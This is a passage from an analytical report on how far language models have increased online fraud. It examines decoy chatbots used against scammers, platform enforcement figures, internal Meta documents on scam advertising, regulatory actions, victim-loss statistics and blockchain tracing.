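Chatterbox uses a language model to talk to scammers, while people supervise the conversations. It has 37 invented personas with jobs, families, hobbies and artificial selfies. The software reposts and likes things on social media to make their accounts look active, then waits for strangers to write first.

Li and colleagues had done similar work by hand with YouTube scammers, but their exchanges were short. A month of chat takes far more time, which is one reason very few complete transcripts of romance-baiting exist. A language model makes the chat itself cheap, although supervision, phones and accounts cost extra.

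Chatterbox is more useful for collecting information than for wasting scammers' time, which is what Herley wanted decoys to do. It can reveal which apps and payment addresses a group uses, and companies or police can block these even if the scammer rewords the next message. Researchers can also vary the invented person's answers, for instance by having them say they own the wrong kind of phone, and observe how scammers adapt.

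Decoys attract a biased sample of scammers, those who look for English-speaking targets on the chosen social networks. They can also produce false positives. An honest person who writes to one of the invented accounts might spend days getting to know somebody who doesn't exist, so a supervisor checks early that the conversation looks like a scam. The decoy in the 28-day example never installed the trading app or sent any money, and a scammer may reveal the wallet address, the detail investigators most need, only to somebody who is ready to pay.

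## Platform enforcement data

Large platforms can inspect far more accounts than researchers using decoys can, and some publish how many accounts, advertisements and reviews they remove. These counts are much larger than those in any study of fraud. But each platform counts only what it caught under its own rules, so the totals are weak evidence of how much fraud exists and even weaker evidence of how much AI has added to it.

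### The latest figures

Most of the Meta totals below come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), in which the company says it is only beginning to share data on scams. The number of fake accounts comes from Meta's *Scam Protection Center*, and the WhatsApp total from TechRepublic's *6.8M WhatsApp Accounts Shut Down in Meta's Fight Against Scam Networks* (2025). The advertising figures are from Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* (2026), and Google's review count is from Samantaray's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (2026). The 2024 figures for the review site Trustpilot are from TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*, and the 2025 figures are from BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Review Tools to Boost Brand Visibility* (2026).

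| Platform and period | What the platform counted | Number | Share caught early or by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Scam advertisements it removed | 159 million | 92% before anyone reported them |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2025 | Accounts associated with criminal scam centres | 10.9 million | – |
| WhatsApp, first half of 2025 | Accounts associated with scam operations | 6.8 million | – |
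| Facebook, last quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts of every kind | 1.1 billion | 99.9% before anyone could report them |
| Google, 2025 | Advertisements it blocked or removed under any policy | 8.3 billion | Over 99% before anyone saw them |
| Google, 2025 | Advertisements that broke the policies most closely associated with scams | 602 million | – |
| Google, 2025 | Advertiser accounts it suspended for any reason | 24.9 million | – |
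| Google, 2025 | Advertiser accounts it suspended for scam-related activity | 4 million | – |
| Google Maps, 2025 | Reviews that broke any policy | 292 million | – |
| Trustpilot, 2024 | Fake reviews it removed | 4.5 million | 90% by software |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | Fake reviews it removed | 7.8 million | 91% by software |

The largest enforcement figures are the least specific to fraud. Google's 8.3 billion blocked advertisements include ones that broke rules on trademarks, alcohol or the use of personal data, and only about 7% fall under the policies Google associates with scams. The categories Google lists add up to about 5.3 billion, so roughly 3 billion advertisements broke rules that its report does not list. The number of fake accounts Facebook removed in one quarter was about 100 times the number of accounts Meta linked to scam centres in a year.

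Rows that look similar can also use different definitions. Google published more than a billion Maps reviews in 2025 and blocked or removed 292 million, or up to 23% of the combined total. Trustpilot's 4.5 million removals were 7.4% of the 61 million reviews posted in 2024, according to 9colonne's *Trustpilot AI powered software scores major win against fake reviews*. Google counts every review that breaks a policy and Trustpilot only those it considers fake, so these rates don't show that fake reviews are three times as common on Maps.

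### Why a total rises

The number of items a platform removes is the number that break its rules multiplied by the share it catches. Trustpilot removed 73% more fake reviews in 2025 than in 2024. This could mean that people posted 73% more fakes and Trustpilot caught the same share, that Trustpilot caught a larger share of the same number (for example, 87% instead of 50%), or some combination of the two.

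Better detection can suddenly raise enforcement totals. In July 2026, after a tip from the police in Singapore, Meta acted against 3.64 million dormant "shell pages" on Facebook and Instagram that were ready for use in scams (Sun, 2026, *3.6m 'shell pages' on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams*). That is a third of the number of scam-centre accounts Meta removed from the two platforms in 2025, but it came from a single tip, and the pages may have existed for a long time. In October, a joint operation against West African networks added another 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups (NigerianEye, 2026, *Meta removes 3.7m accounts in crackdown on West African scam networks*). Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes it as the largest operation of its kind, with 14 other companies and police from ten countries. The totals for 2026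 will therefore probably be much higher than those for 2025, even if scammers opened no more accounts than before.

A change of definition can also look like a change in fraud. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) puts the number of scam-centre accounts at nearly 12 million for the first half of 2025, more than the 10.9 million that Meta later gave for the whole year. Only the first figure includes WhatsApp. Without WhatsApp's 6.8 million accounts, the half-year figure is about 5 million, which fits the annual total. Reviewer training can affect the figures too. In early 2026 Meta's estimate of how often Instagram users see nudity rose by about half, which the company attributed to changes in how its reviewers labelled the samples.

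Google's figures make it hard to tell whether abuse is rising or falling. PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* reports that Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025. Although suspensions fell by more than a third in 2025, the number of advertisements that Google blocked or removed rose by 63%, from 5.1 billion to 8.3 billion.

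Shopifreaks' *Google blocked a record 8.3 billion ads in 2025* (2026) reports that Google attributes the drop in account suspensions to its Gemini models, which now pick out individual advertisements instead of whole accounts. Google also says that it cut wrongful suspensions by 80%. For that cut alone to explain the fall of 14.3 million, nearly half of the 2024 suspensions would have to have been wrong. The advertising consultancy StubGroup doubts from its own experience that wrongful suspensions fell that much.

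Google also reports restricted advertisements, which can run only in some places or for some audiences. StubGroup notes that these fell from 9.1 billion in 2024 to 4.8 billion in 2025. If no advertisement is counted as both blocked and restricted, Google acted against 14.2 billion in 2024 and 13.1 billion in 2025, a fall of 8%. So the record number of blocked advertisements may mostly reflect stricter treatment of ones that Google would previously have restricted. Google attributes part of the increase in blocked advertisements to scammers' use of generative AI, but does not say how much.

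Trustpilot's software removed about 4.1 million reviews in 2024, 53% more than in 2023, and 7.1 million in 2025. Language models made fake reviews easier to write over this period, but Trustpilot was also improving its software, which it credits for the 53% increase.

### What a "proactive" rate leaves out

Platforms often report a proactive rate, the share of removed items that they found before any user reported them. Meta's 92% means it found about 146 million of the 159 million scam advertisements it removed, and users reported the other 13 million first. These figures exclude scam advertisements that nobody caught.

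A platform can raise its proactive rate, the share of removed advertisements that it found before users reported them, by acting on fewer user reports. Suppose scammers place 1,000 advertisements and the platform's software finds 460 of them. Users report 400 of the others, but staff act on only 40 of these reports. The platform has then removed 500 advertisements, 92% of them proactively, and left the other 500 up. If staff had acted on all 400 reports, the platform would have removed 860 advertisements, but its proactive rate would have been 53%.

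Outsiders can estimate the share of fraud a platform misses only by finding fraud themselves and tracking the platform's response. The two YouTube studies described earlier did this, and in both, YouTube closed fewer than half of the scam accounts within six months. The British consumer organisation Which? tested review sites with fakes of its own. Its *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* reports that two reviewers posted the same French text, which translates as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!" One of these fake reviewers had also praised a business that had a 4.9-star score despite a Trustpilot warning about it. People who had reviewed nothing else gave 91% of that business's five-star ratings.

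Removal counts also give an advertisement that a million people saw the same weight as one that nobody saw. Prevalence, the share of all views that go to prohibited content, is more informative, and a platform can estimate it by having reviewers label a random sample of views. Meta uses prevalence for nudity, and its staff made a related estimate for scam advertisements that the company did not announce.

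### What Reuters found inside Meta

In late 2025 Reuters published a series of investigations based on internal Meta documents from the previous four years (collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to a document from December 2024, Meta's platforms showed users about 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. This figure counts views, so the 159 million advertisements Meta removed can't be subtracted from it. By this count, though, users were still seeing such advertisements billions of times a day while Meta was removing hundreds of thousands of advertisements a day.

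Meta earned about $7 billion a year from this category. If that figure and the estimate of views are both right, scammers paid about $1.28 per thousand views. According to a projection in another document, 10.1% of Meta's revenue in 2024, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Most people quote the $16 billion, but it includes advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so the $7 billion is closer to Meta's income from fraud.

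Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later found the true share to be lower, but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how meaningful that fall is. People who get no answer may stop reporting, and in 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports a week from users whom fraudsters had messaged. Stone's figure covers advertisements and a later period, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

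Somebody hijacked a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to announce that she had become rich with cryptocurrency and had bought land for a dream home. By her estimate, Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. Mike Lavery, a former colleague, lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to a friend with a good reputation, and at least four other military colleagues also lost money. The fake testimonial was very effective because it came from a real person's account, and using a language model to write the posts would have made little difference.

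The documents also show how much fraud can fall outside a platform's definition. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff decided only 23% broke its rules. The others included fake concert tickets and job offers from people who falsely claimed to represent large technology companies. If such advertisements break no rule, they don't count as missed scams.

### Ninety-five per cent certain

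Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud, according to the documents. The level of such a threshold implies how the platform weighs the two kinds of mistake. Let L be the loss from banning an honest advertiser and H the loss from leaving a fraudster in place, both as the platform values them. If p is the probability of fraud, banning makes sense when

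p · H > (1 − p) · L

so the best threshold is L/(L + H). A threshold of 95% is right if wrongly banning a business is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place. At 80%, it would be 4 times as bad. A small business may depend on its advertisements, so L is not trivial. But H here is the loss to Meta, and most of the harm from a fraudster falls on the victims, while the fraudster pays Meta. That pushes the threshold up.

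Meta made suspected advertisers below the threshold pay more to win its ad auctions, and called these higher prices "penalty bids". In Herley's terms, they raise the cost of reaching each target, which should drive out the least profitable scammers and leave those who take the most from each victim. Lawfare points out that Meta profits from the penalty, and argues that the policy is just as likely to encourage it to accept risky advertisements. Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. If so, the policy did not increase Meta's revenue overall, though banning the same advertisers would have reduced it more.

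Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had collected at least eight flags for financial fraud, and some large spenders could collect more than 500 before being blocked. In early 2025, the team that vetted advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in six months. Higher-risk scam advertisements brought in about $3.5 billion in six months, so under the limit the team could have removed less than 4% of that income. Stone said the 0.15% was a projection rather than a hard limit.

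Meta's systems also help scammers find targets. Users who click on a scam advertisement are likely to see more of them, because the software shows people what seems to interest them. Herley thought email scammers could not sort targets this accurately, but Meta sees the clicks on every advertiser's ads, so scammers on its platforms get some of the benefit without collecting any data.

### Identity checks and where the fraud goes

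Anyone with an email address or phone number could open an account and buy most kinds of advertisement, and a banned advertiser could register again. Verifying identities makes new accounts harder to get. Meta's staff estimated in 2024 that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion a year at the 2024 level. Meta decided to do this only where the law required it.

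Taiwan made advertiser verification compulsory, and Meta's staff calculated that the threatened fines of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement would exceed the company's profits there. Meta complied before the deadline. The table compares the effects of this and other measures.

| Measure | Reported effect | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks in Taiwan and Singapore, in Meta's own tests | Scam advertisements fell at once by up to 29% | Meta showed many of the blocked advertisements in other countries |
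| Taiwan's rules, according to its digital ministry | Investment scam advertisements fell by 96% over a year, and impersonation by 94% | Taiwan also scanned advertisements with AI, opened a reporting portal and fined Meta |
| Meta's special team for advertisers in China | Banned content fell from 19% to 9% of advertising revenue from China in the second half of 2024 | Meta disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025 |

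The figures of 29% and 96% don't necessarily conflict. Meta measured the immediate effect of identity checks on scam advertisements, while the ministry's figure covers several measures over a year and only two kinds of scam. The ministry also has a reason to present its law as a success. Meta's estimate is probably the better guide to what the checks achieve by themselves, since the company had little reason to exaggerate the effect of a rule it was resisting. In another Meta analysis, verified advertisers in Taiwan still placed half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones.

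The drop in Taiwan overstates the worldwide benefit. Scammers often choose several countries for one advertisement, and when Meta blocked it in Taiwan, the auction system shifted the spending to the others. According to one document, the harm would move along with the revenue. Language models may make this easier, since a scammer who loses one country can have the same advertisement translated for another in seconds. The results from Taiwan and Singapore therefore support checks in every country at once much more strongly than further checks in single countries.

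A Reuters experiment in November 2025 showed how scammers avoid Meta's advertising checks by renting accounts. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, told three agencies that he intended to break Meta's rules, and each set up an account for $30 or less, paid in cryptocurrency. Large Chinese agencies were renting out the accounts, which came with protection from automatic removal. His advertisements asked whether people wanted a 10% weekly return, which would multiply their money 142-fold in a year. Meta's system stopped him from advertising in Taiwan and Singapore, but elsewhere the advertisements reached more than 20,000 people and brought in more than three dozen enquiries.

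Horwitz had planned to spend about $300, or at most about $8 per enquiry. At list price, a month of chat costs about twice that with GPT-6 Sol and less than a tenth of it with GPT-6 Luna. For an investment fraudster who uses a cheap language model, finding an interested person may therefore cost more than chatting with them for a month. If so, raising the price of accounts or advertisements would discourage fraud more than raising the price of text.

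Scammers can also get past identity checks. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its business in China reported that scammers used AI to produce fake documents in case Meta asked for them. Scammers can avoid the check entirely by renting someone else's verified account. An identity check is therefore useful only as long as a convincing identity costs more than the scammer earns before losing it.

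Meta has since extended verification voluntarily. It wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, according to Mobile Marketing Reads. Because the target is a share of revenue, a scammer who opens a new account for every campaign could easily stay within the remaining 10%. Google says it has already verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

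### Regulators and courts since the investigations

Within weeks of the first Reuters article, two US senators asked the SEC and the FTC to investigate Meta, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued the company. On 22 October 2026 Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta, after a similar lawsuit by Santa Clara County in California. According to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, the state's complaint, which no court has yet tested, alleges that Meta carried the advertisements and helped to design them and aim them at vulnerable people.

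Private lawsuits have had less success. A federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over advertisements for pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up the price of a stock and then sell their own shares. The investors said that Meta's AI tools had enabled schemes that cost them nearly $30 million. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that the judge found that federal securities law bars such state-law claims. Two financial professionals also sued Meta because scammers had impersonated them, and a judge called Meta's arguments in that case "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. In another suit, Meta argues that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To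 Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that millions of scam advertisements had billions of views in the EU. The Commission found that Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, often automatically. It suggests identity checks for advertisers, better reporting tools and the exchange of warnings with banks.

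Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 16 million accounts and 159 million advertisements in the last year, according to Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026). The advertisement count matches the 2025 figure, but the account count is well above the 10.9 million for that year, so the two account counts probably cover different periods or sets of accounts.

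A final decision against Meta could change how it weighs fines against advertising income. Its staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, much less than it earned from scam advertisements or stood to lose from worldwide identity checks. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a fine might come only once, while Meta would lose the income from blocked advertisers every year.

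Regulators also need evidence that Meta cannot clean up before they see it. In Japan, Meta's staff learned that officials were searching its public ad library for scams. The staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what they found, until several days passed without a hit. Stone said this was not misleading, because the ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. But the search results were no longer a fair sample of what users saw, and a Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the decline.

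### Counting AI-made fraud

None of the totals in the first table separate fraud that scammers made with AI from the rest. Many of the reports include percentages for AI, but these refer to the platforms' own software. Trustpilot's 91%, for example, is the share of fake reviews that its systems removed automatically, whether a person or a language model wrote them.

Google's figure for impersonation is the closest available to a count of advertiser accounts that used AI for fraud. In 2024 Google suspended more than 700,000 accounts, under 2% of its total suspensions that year, for impersonating public figures and brands, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Google's new Ads Safety Report*. It had tightened the policy in response to AI-generated images and voices of celebrities. The figure includes accounts that used ordinary photographs with false captions, so the number that used AI is lower.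 It also excludes fraud that used AI-written text without impersonating a public figure or brand. AI companies publish cases of scammers they have banned, but those cases are too selective to show how much fraud uses AI.

A platform would also find AI-made fraud hard to define, because it offers AI to its advertisers. When Horwitz placed his test advertisements, a Meta tool suggested ten variants with AI-generated people and new text, one of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". He declined because the claims were false. Honest businesses get similar suggestions, so a count of scam advertisements made with AI could rise only because advertisers of all kinds were using AI more. To estimate how much AI helps scammers, a platform would have to compare victims' losses from advertisements made with and without it, but victims usually lose the money later, somewhere the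 platform cannot see.

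## Loss statistics and blockchain records

Victims report their losses to the police, regulators and pollsters, and companies that trace cryptocurrency can see payments arrive. These records measure the harm but reveal little about how scammers wrote their messages. Evidence about AI use therefore depends on what victims noticed or what scammers bought.

### What the FBI's AI label counts

The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to label complaints that involve AI. These made up 22,364 of about a million complaints and $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or about 4%. Most of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment fraud, and they made up about 7% of all investment fraud losses. The averages in the table are the FBI's loss totals divided by its complaint counts.

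| Type of crime | Complaints with the AI label | Share of complaints | Share of losses | Average loss with the label | Average loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% | $39,900 | $20,300 |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,400 |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% | $18,200 | $14,600 |

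The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It covers victims who recognised a deepfake, suspected that a chatbot wrote the messages, or paid for a fictitious AI trading program. It does not cover a victim who never realised that the scammer used ChatGPT for every reply.

The formula for correcting text detectors helps here, with the victims as the detector. Let p be the share of investment frauds that used AI, T the share of those victims who mention it, and F the share of other victims who mention AI anyway. The FBI's 6% is then p·T + (1 − p)·F, and very different situations produce it:

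- Every fraud used AI, and 6% of victims mentioned it.
- Half of the frauds used AI. Of their victims 11% mentioned it, and so did 1% of the others.
- Only 2% of the frauds used AI. Half of their victims mentioned it, and so did about 5% of the others.

The complaints cannot distinguish between these cases. The third case is hard to believe for scam compounds, where insiders described daily use of ChatGPT.

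Many victims probably do not realise that AI was involved. The FBI cites the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion as evidence of how many, but the gap would be just as wide if scammers hardly used AI.

Across all internet crime, the average loss in AI-labelled complaints is about twice that in other complaints. Much of this difference comes from the mix of crimes, since investment fraud makes up a fifth of the labelled complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss is 24% higher in labelled complaints, and within romance fraud it is lower. Even the 24% difference may be unrelated to persuasion. People who lost more may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI, and a fake AI trading program may attract people with more savings.

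People aged 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else, including people who gave no age. Scammers may use AI less on older people, but older people may also notice it less often or report different crimes.

### Asking victims directly

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. Of these, 472 said a scammer had taken money from them or someone in their household in 2025. When Gallup asked what the scam had involved, 12% of the 472 chose AI or a deepfake. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 9% and 15%.

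Gallup's 12% is about five times the FBI's 2.2%, but the two figures measure different things. Gallup offered every respondent AI as a possible answer, while the FBI's figure depends on people mentioning AI when they describe the crime. Gallup also covered scams that never reached the authorities, and only 13% of victims had told the FTC or federal law enforcement. Its 12% applies to scams of every kind, of which 19% involved an investment opportunity and 40% involved a website that collected financial or personal details.

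Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. The FBI's figure has the same problem, so neither is an estimate of how many scams used AI. Gallup's figure probably includes more guesses as well as more real cases, because it comes from a direct question.

### Britain's rise of almost 400%

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned about AI investment scams in November 2026. In an FCA poll (2026), one in three British adults thought they had come across an AI-made investment promotion in the previous year. According to Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*, reports of investment fraud that mention suspected AI rose from 193 in the financial year 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26.

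City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million every day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) counts 34,673 reports of investment fraud in calendar year 2025, so the 956 reports in which AI came up are roughly 2.8% of the total. Kroll's *The Fraud Angle* (2026) gives 25,843 reports for 2024, which puts the earlier share at about 0.7%. The periods do not match exactly, but a few months' difference hardly matters when the shares are so small.

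Reports that mention AI rose by 763, while all investment fraud reports rose by more than 8,000. Even if none of those 763 frauds would have happened without AI, they would explain only about 9% of the increase. AI that victims didn't notice could explain more, but the rise of almost 400% in reports that mention AI doesn't measure that.

Two other changes could have raised the number of mentions. Far more people now know what AI can do, so a victim in 2026 is more likely to suspect it than one in 2024. Report Fraud also replaced Action Fraud as the reporting service in December 2025, during the second of the two financial years. According to Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*, the average time for handling a report fell from 37 days to five in the first half of 2026. A faster service may encourage more people to report, and a new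 form may lead them to describe the fraud differently.

The average loss per report, calculated from police totals, changed little, from about £25,100 in 2024 to about £25,400 in 2025. The FCA gives an average of £28,188 for 2025/26, which covers all victims of investment fraud. Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) puts this average directly below a headline about AI, which could lead readers to think it applies specifically to AI scams.

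In the FCA's poll, 74% of adults under 35 thought they could identify an AI investment scam, compared with 62% of all adults, and 56% believed they had seen an AI-generated promotion, compared with 33% of all adults. In the review experiment by Meng and colleagues, however, confident people were no better than others at recognising generated text. So although the poll is good evidence of what people believe, it is poor evidence of how many promotions used AI.

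### How a few answers can decide a national total

Gallup estimates that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys*, explained why such estimates are sensitive to a few answers. Most people lose nothing to online crime, a few lose a little, and a very few lose a great deal. If a survey of 1,000 people represents 200 million adults, each respondent stands for 200,000, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

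Mistakes in survey answers do not cancel out either, because people can exaggerate a loss by any amount but cannot report one below zero. One careless answer can therefore raise the total far more than another can lower it. Honest answers cause the same problem, because the survey reaches a person with a huge loss only by chance.

Gallup's calculation multiplies three numbers:

5.8% of adults × 267 million adults × $4,371 = about $68 billion

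The 5.8% corresponds to about 300 respondents, each representing some 51,700 adults. Their losses add up to roughly $1.3 million. If Simon, who lost $800,000 to "Emily", had been among them, his answer would have added about $41 billion to the national total. According to Malek Ash's *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, 56% of the scams cost $500 or less. If every victim had lost the median, $500, the national total would be under $8 billion.

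Gallup gives a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. The estimate still suggests that losses are far higher than the $16 billion people reported to the FTC. But the next survey could produce half or twice the total even if fraud did not change, so the method cannot detect a moderate uplift from AI. An estimate of losses to AI scams would depend on only about 57 answers, and Gallup does not publish one.

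Estimates depend on the definition of fraud as well as on the sample. Gallup found that 24% of adults had at some point lost money because a scammer deceived them. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reported 38%, but it also counted the fraudulent use of stolen personal information.

No single complaint can distort a total based on complaints much. Simon's, for example, adds only $800,000 to the FBI's total. But the total leaves out victims who don't report, and it rises when more of them do. Gallup found that victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement about 3% of scams under $125, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more.

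### Multipliers and forecasts

Some organisations try to account for victims who don't report their losses by scaling up the reported total. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, published such an estimate in July. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the estimate as $148.2 billion for 2025, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud.

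Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, and so is the Federation's estimate for cryptocurrency. The Federation appears to have applied one multiplier to every category. If so, the $6.3 billion adds no information beyond the FBI's label, because AI still accounts for the same 4% of losses. A single multiplier also assumes that people report large and small losses equally often, which Gallup's figures contradict.

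Finance Magnates' *Three AI Shifts and a $40 Billion Fraud Problem* reports a widely quoted forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that American losses to fraud enabled by generative AI could rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The FBI's total for losses to every kind of internet crime in 2023 was $12.5 billion, so Deloitte's 2023 figure cannot be a count of reported AI fraud.

Deloitte's forecast implies growth of about 34% a year, which would bring losses to roughly $22 billion in 2025. The FBI reported $20.9 billion that year, again for all internet crime. So far, the forecast has been fairly accurate as a projection of total reported losses. Complaints that mention AI made up about 4% of the reported losses.

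### Scams that pay AI sellers

Blockchain records do not depend on what victims noticed. A blockchain is a public ledger of cryptocurrency payments that lists the wallets involved but not their owners. Chainalysis, a company that sells tracing software, uses other sources, such as charities that help people leave scam compounds, to work out who controls many of these wallets. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) presented the company's findings to a US Senate committee in January.

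Scammers buy many of their tools through "guarantee services", marketplaces that advertise sellers and hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Sellers there offer face-changing software, lists of potential victims, social media accounts, web hosting and AI software, and they build their reputations through ratings and public reviews. After American authorities cut one large marketplace off from the US financial system, its sellers moved their business to others.

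Chainalysis compared scams whose wallets had paid AI sellers, mostly Chinese sellers on Telegram, with scams whose wallets had not. The last row of the table shows daily revenue divided by daily transfers.

| Measure | Scams that paid AI sellers | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |
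| Revenue per transfer | about $138 | about $133 | 1.04 |

Burns Koven interprets the higher number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once, and the higher revenue as a sign that it makes the larger scams more persuasive. The last row supports only the first interpretation, because scams that paid AI sellers received about nine times as many payments but the payments were hardly larger.

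The division is rough because it combines a median with an average. It is also inconclusive, because a more persuasive scammer might get ten payments out of a victim instead of five without making any of them larger. Chainalysis counts transfers, not victims, so its figures cannot distinguish an increase in victims from an increase in payments per victim.

The larger problem is a selection effect. Large operations have more money, staff and reasons to buy tools, and they would earn more than small ones even if the tools were useless. An invented example reproduces the gap without any effect from AI. Of 1,000 scams, 76 are large and earn $5 million each, while 924 are small and earn $500,000 each. Thirty of the large ones and 20 of the small ones buy from AI sellers.

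| Group | Large scams | Small scams | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from AI sellers | 30 | 20 | $3.2 million |
| Did not buy | 46 | 904 | about $718,000 |

About 39% of the large scams and 2% of the small ones are buyers here, which seems a modest difference for businesses of such different sizes.

Other comparisons in the same testimony suggest that selection is strong. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much money as regular scams. Those that bought phishing kits, ready-made software for fake websites and messages, took 688 times as much. If a kit really caused that difference, a fraudster who would have made $1,000 could expect $688,000 after buying one, and sellers would have a strong reason to use the kits themselves. The 4.5 ratio is small by comparison, and the testimony does not show how much of it would remain among operations of equal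 size.

Tracing can create a similar bias. Investigators have more chances to link a wallet to an AI seller if it receives thousands of payments than if it receives ten. Some wallets also mix the income of many scams. Chainalysis traced the ransom of one trafficked worker to a central wallet that held hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds. If an organisation buys one AI tool and runs fifty scams through shared wallets, it is unclear which scams used the tool.

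Untraced AI use biases the ratio in the opposite direction. Burns Koven notes that many scammers pay for AI through ordinary channels, which leave no trace on a blockchain. The comparison group therefore includes scams that used ChatGPT with a free account or a bank card. If language models raise revenue, these scams raise the comparison group's revenue and lower the ratio. The AI sellers also offer face-swapping and deepfake software, so the ratio would not isolate the effect of machine-written text even without selection bias.

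Blockchain records give some indication of how much of the work in romance-baiting scams people still do. Since about 2022, payments to these scams have dropped noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday, after adjustment for trends and seasons. Chainalysis uses this as evidence that the scammers work in East and Southeast Asia. The drop also suggests that the scams still needed staff, since software could keep chatting through the holiday. However, the launderers and the senior staff who close deals may take the week off too, so the drop does not show who writes the daily messages. If the drop shrank over several years, that would be a sign of more automation.

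### Reported losses in four countries

If language models had greatly increased fraud everywhere, losses should have risen in most countries after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore make a useful comparison because English is widely spoken in all four, so scammers could use the same tools in each. The table covers the first two years after the release. Each country counts different things, so only the trends are comparable.

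| Country and source | What the figures cover | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, FBI | All internet crime that people reported to the FBI | $10.3bn | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | +61% |
| United Kingdom, UK Finance (the banks' trade body) | Bank transfers that fraudsters tricked customers into making | £485m | £460m | £451m | −7% |
| Australia, National Anti-Scam Centre | Scams that people reported to public bodies and banks | A$3.1bn | A$2.7bn | A$2.0bn | −35% |
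| Singapore, police | Scams that people reported to the police | S$661m | S$652m | S$1.1bn | +67% |

Losses rose by more than 60% in two countries and fell in the other two, so something other than the availability of language models must explain most of the difference.

In 2023, Australia opened the National Anti-Scam Centre, which brings together reports from banks, police and regulators. That year, the financial regulator also began having fake investment websites taken down, and large banks delayed or limited payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Reported losses to investment scams fell from about A$1.5 billion in 2022 to A$945 million in 2024, without a general rule that banks must reimburse victims.

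The decline shows that ordinary obstacles to payment can outweigh whatever language models added for scammers. That fits the economic argument that payment channels are among the inputs that stay scarce when text becomes cheap to produce. The decline does not rule out uplift there, because losses might have fallen by half without language models.

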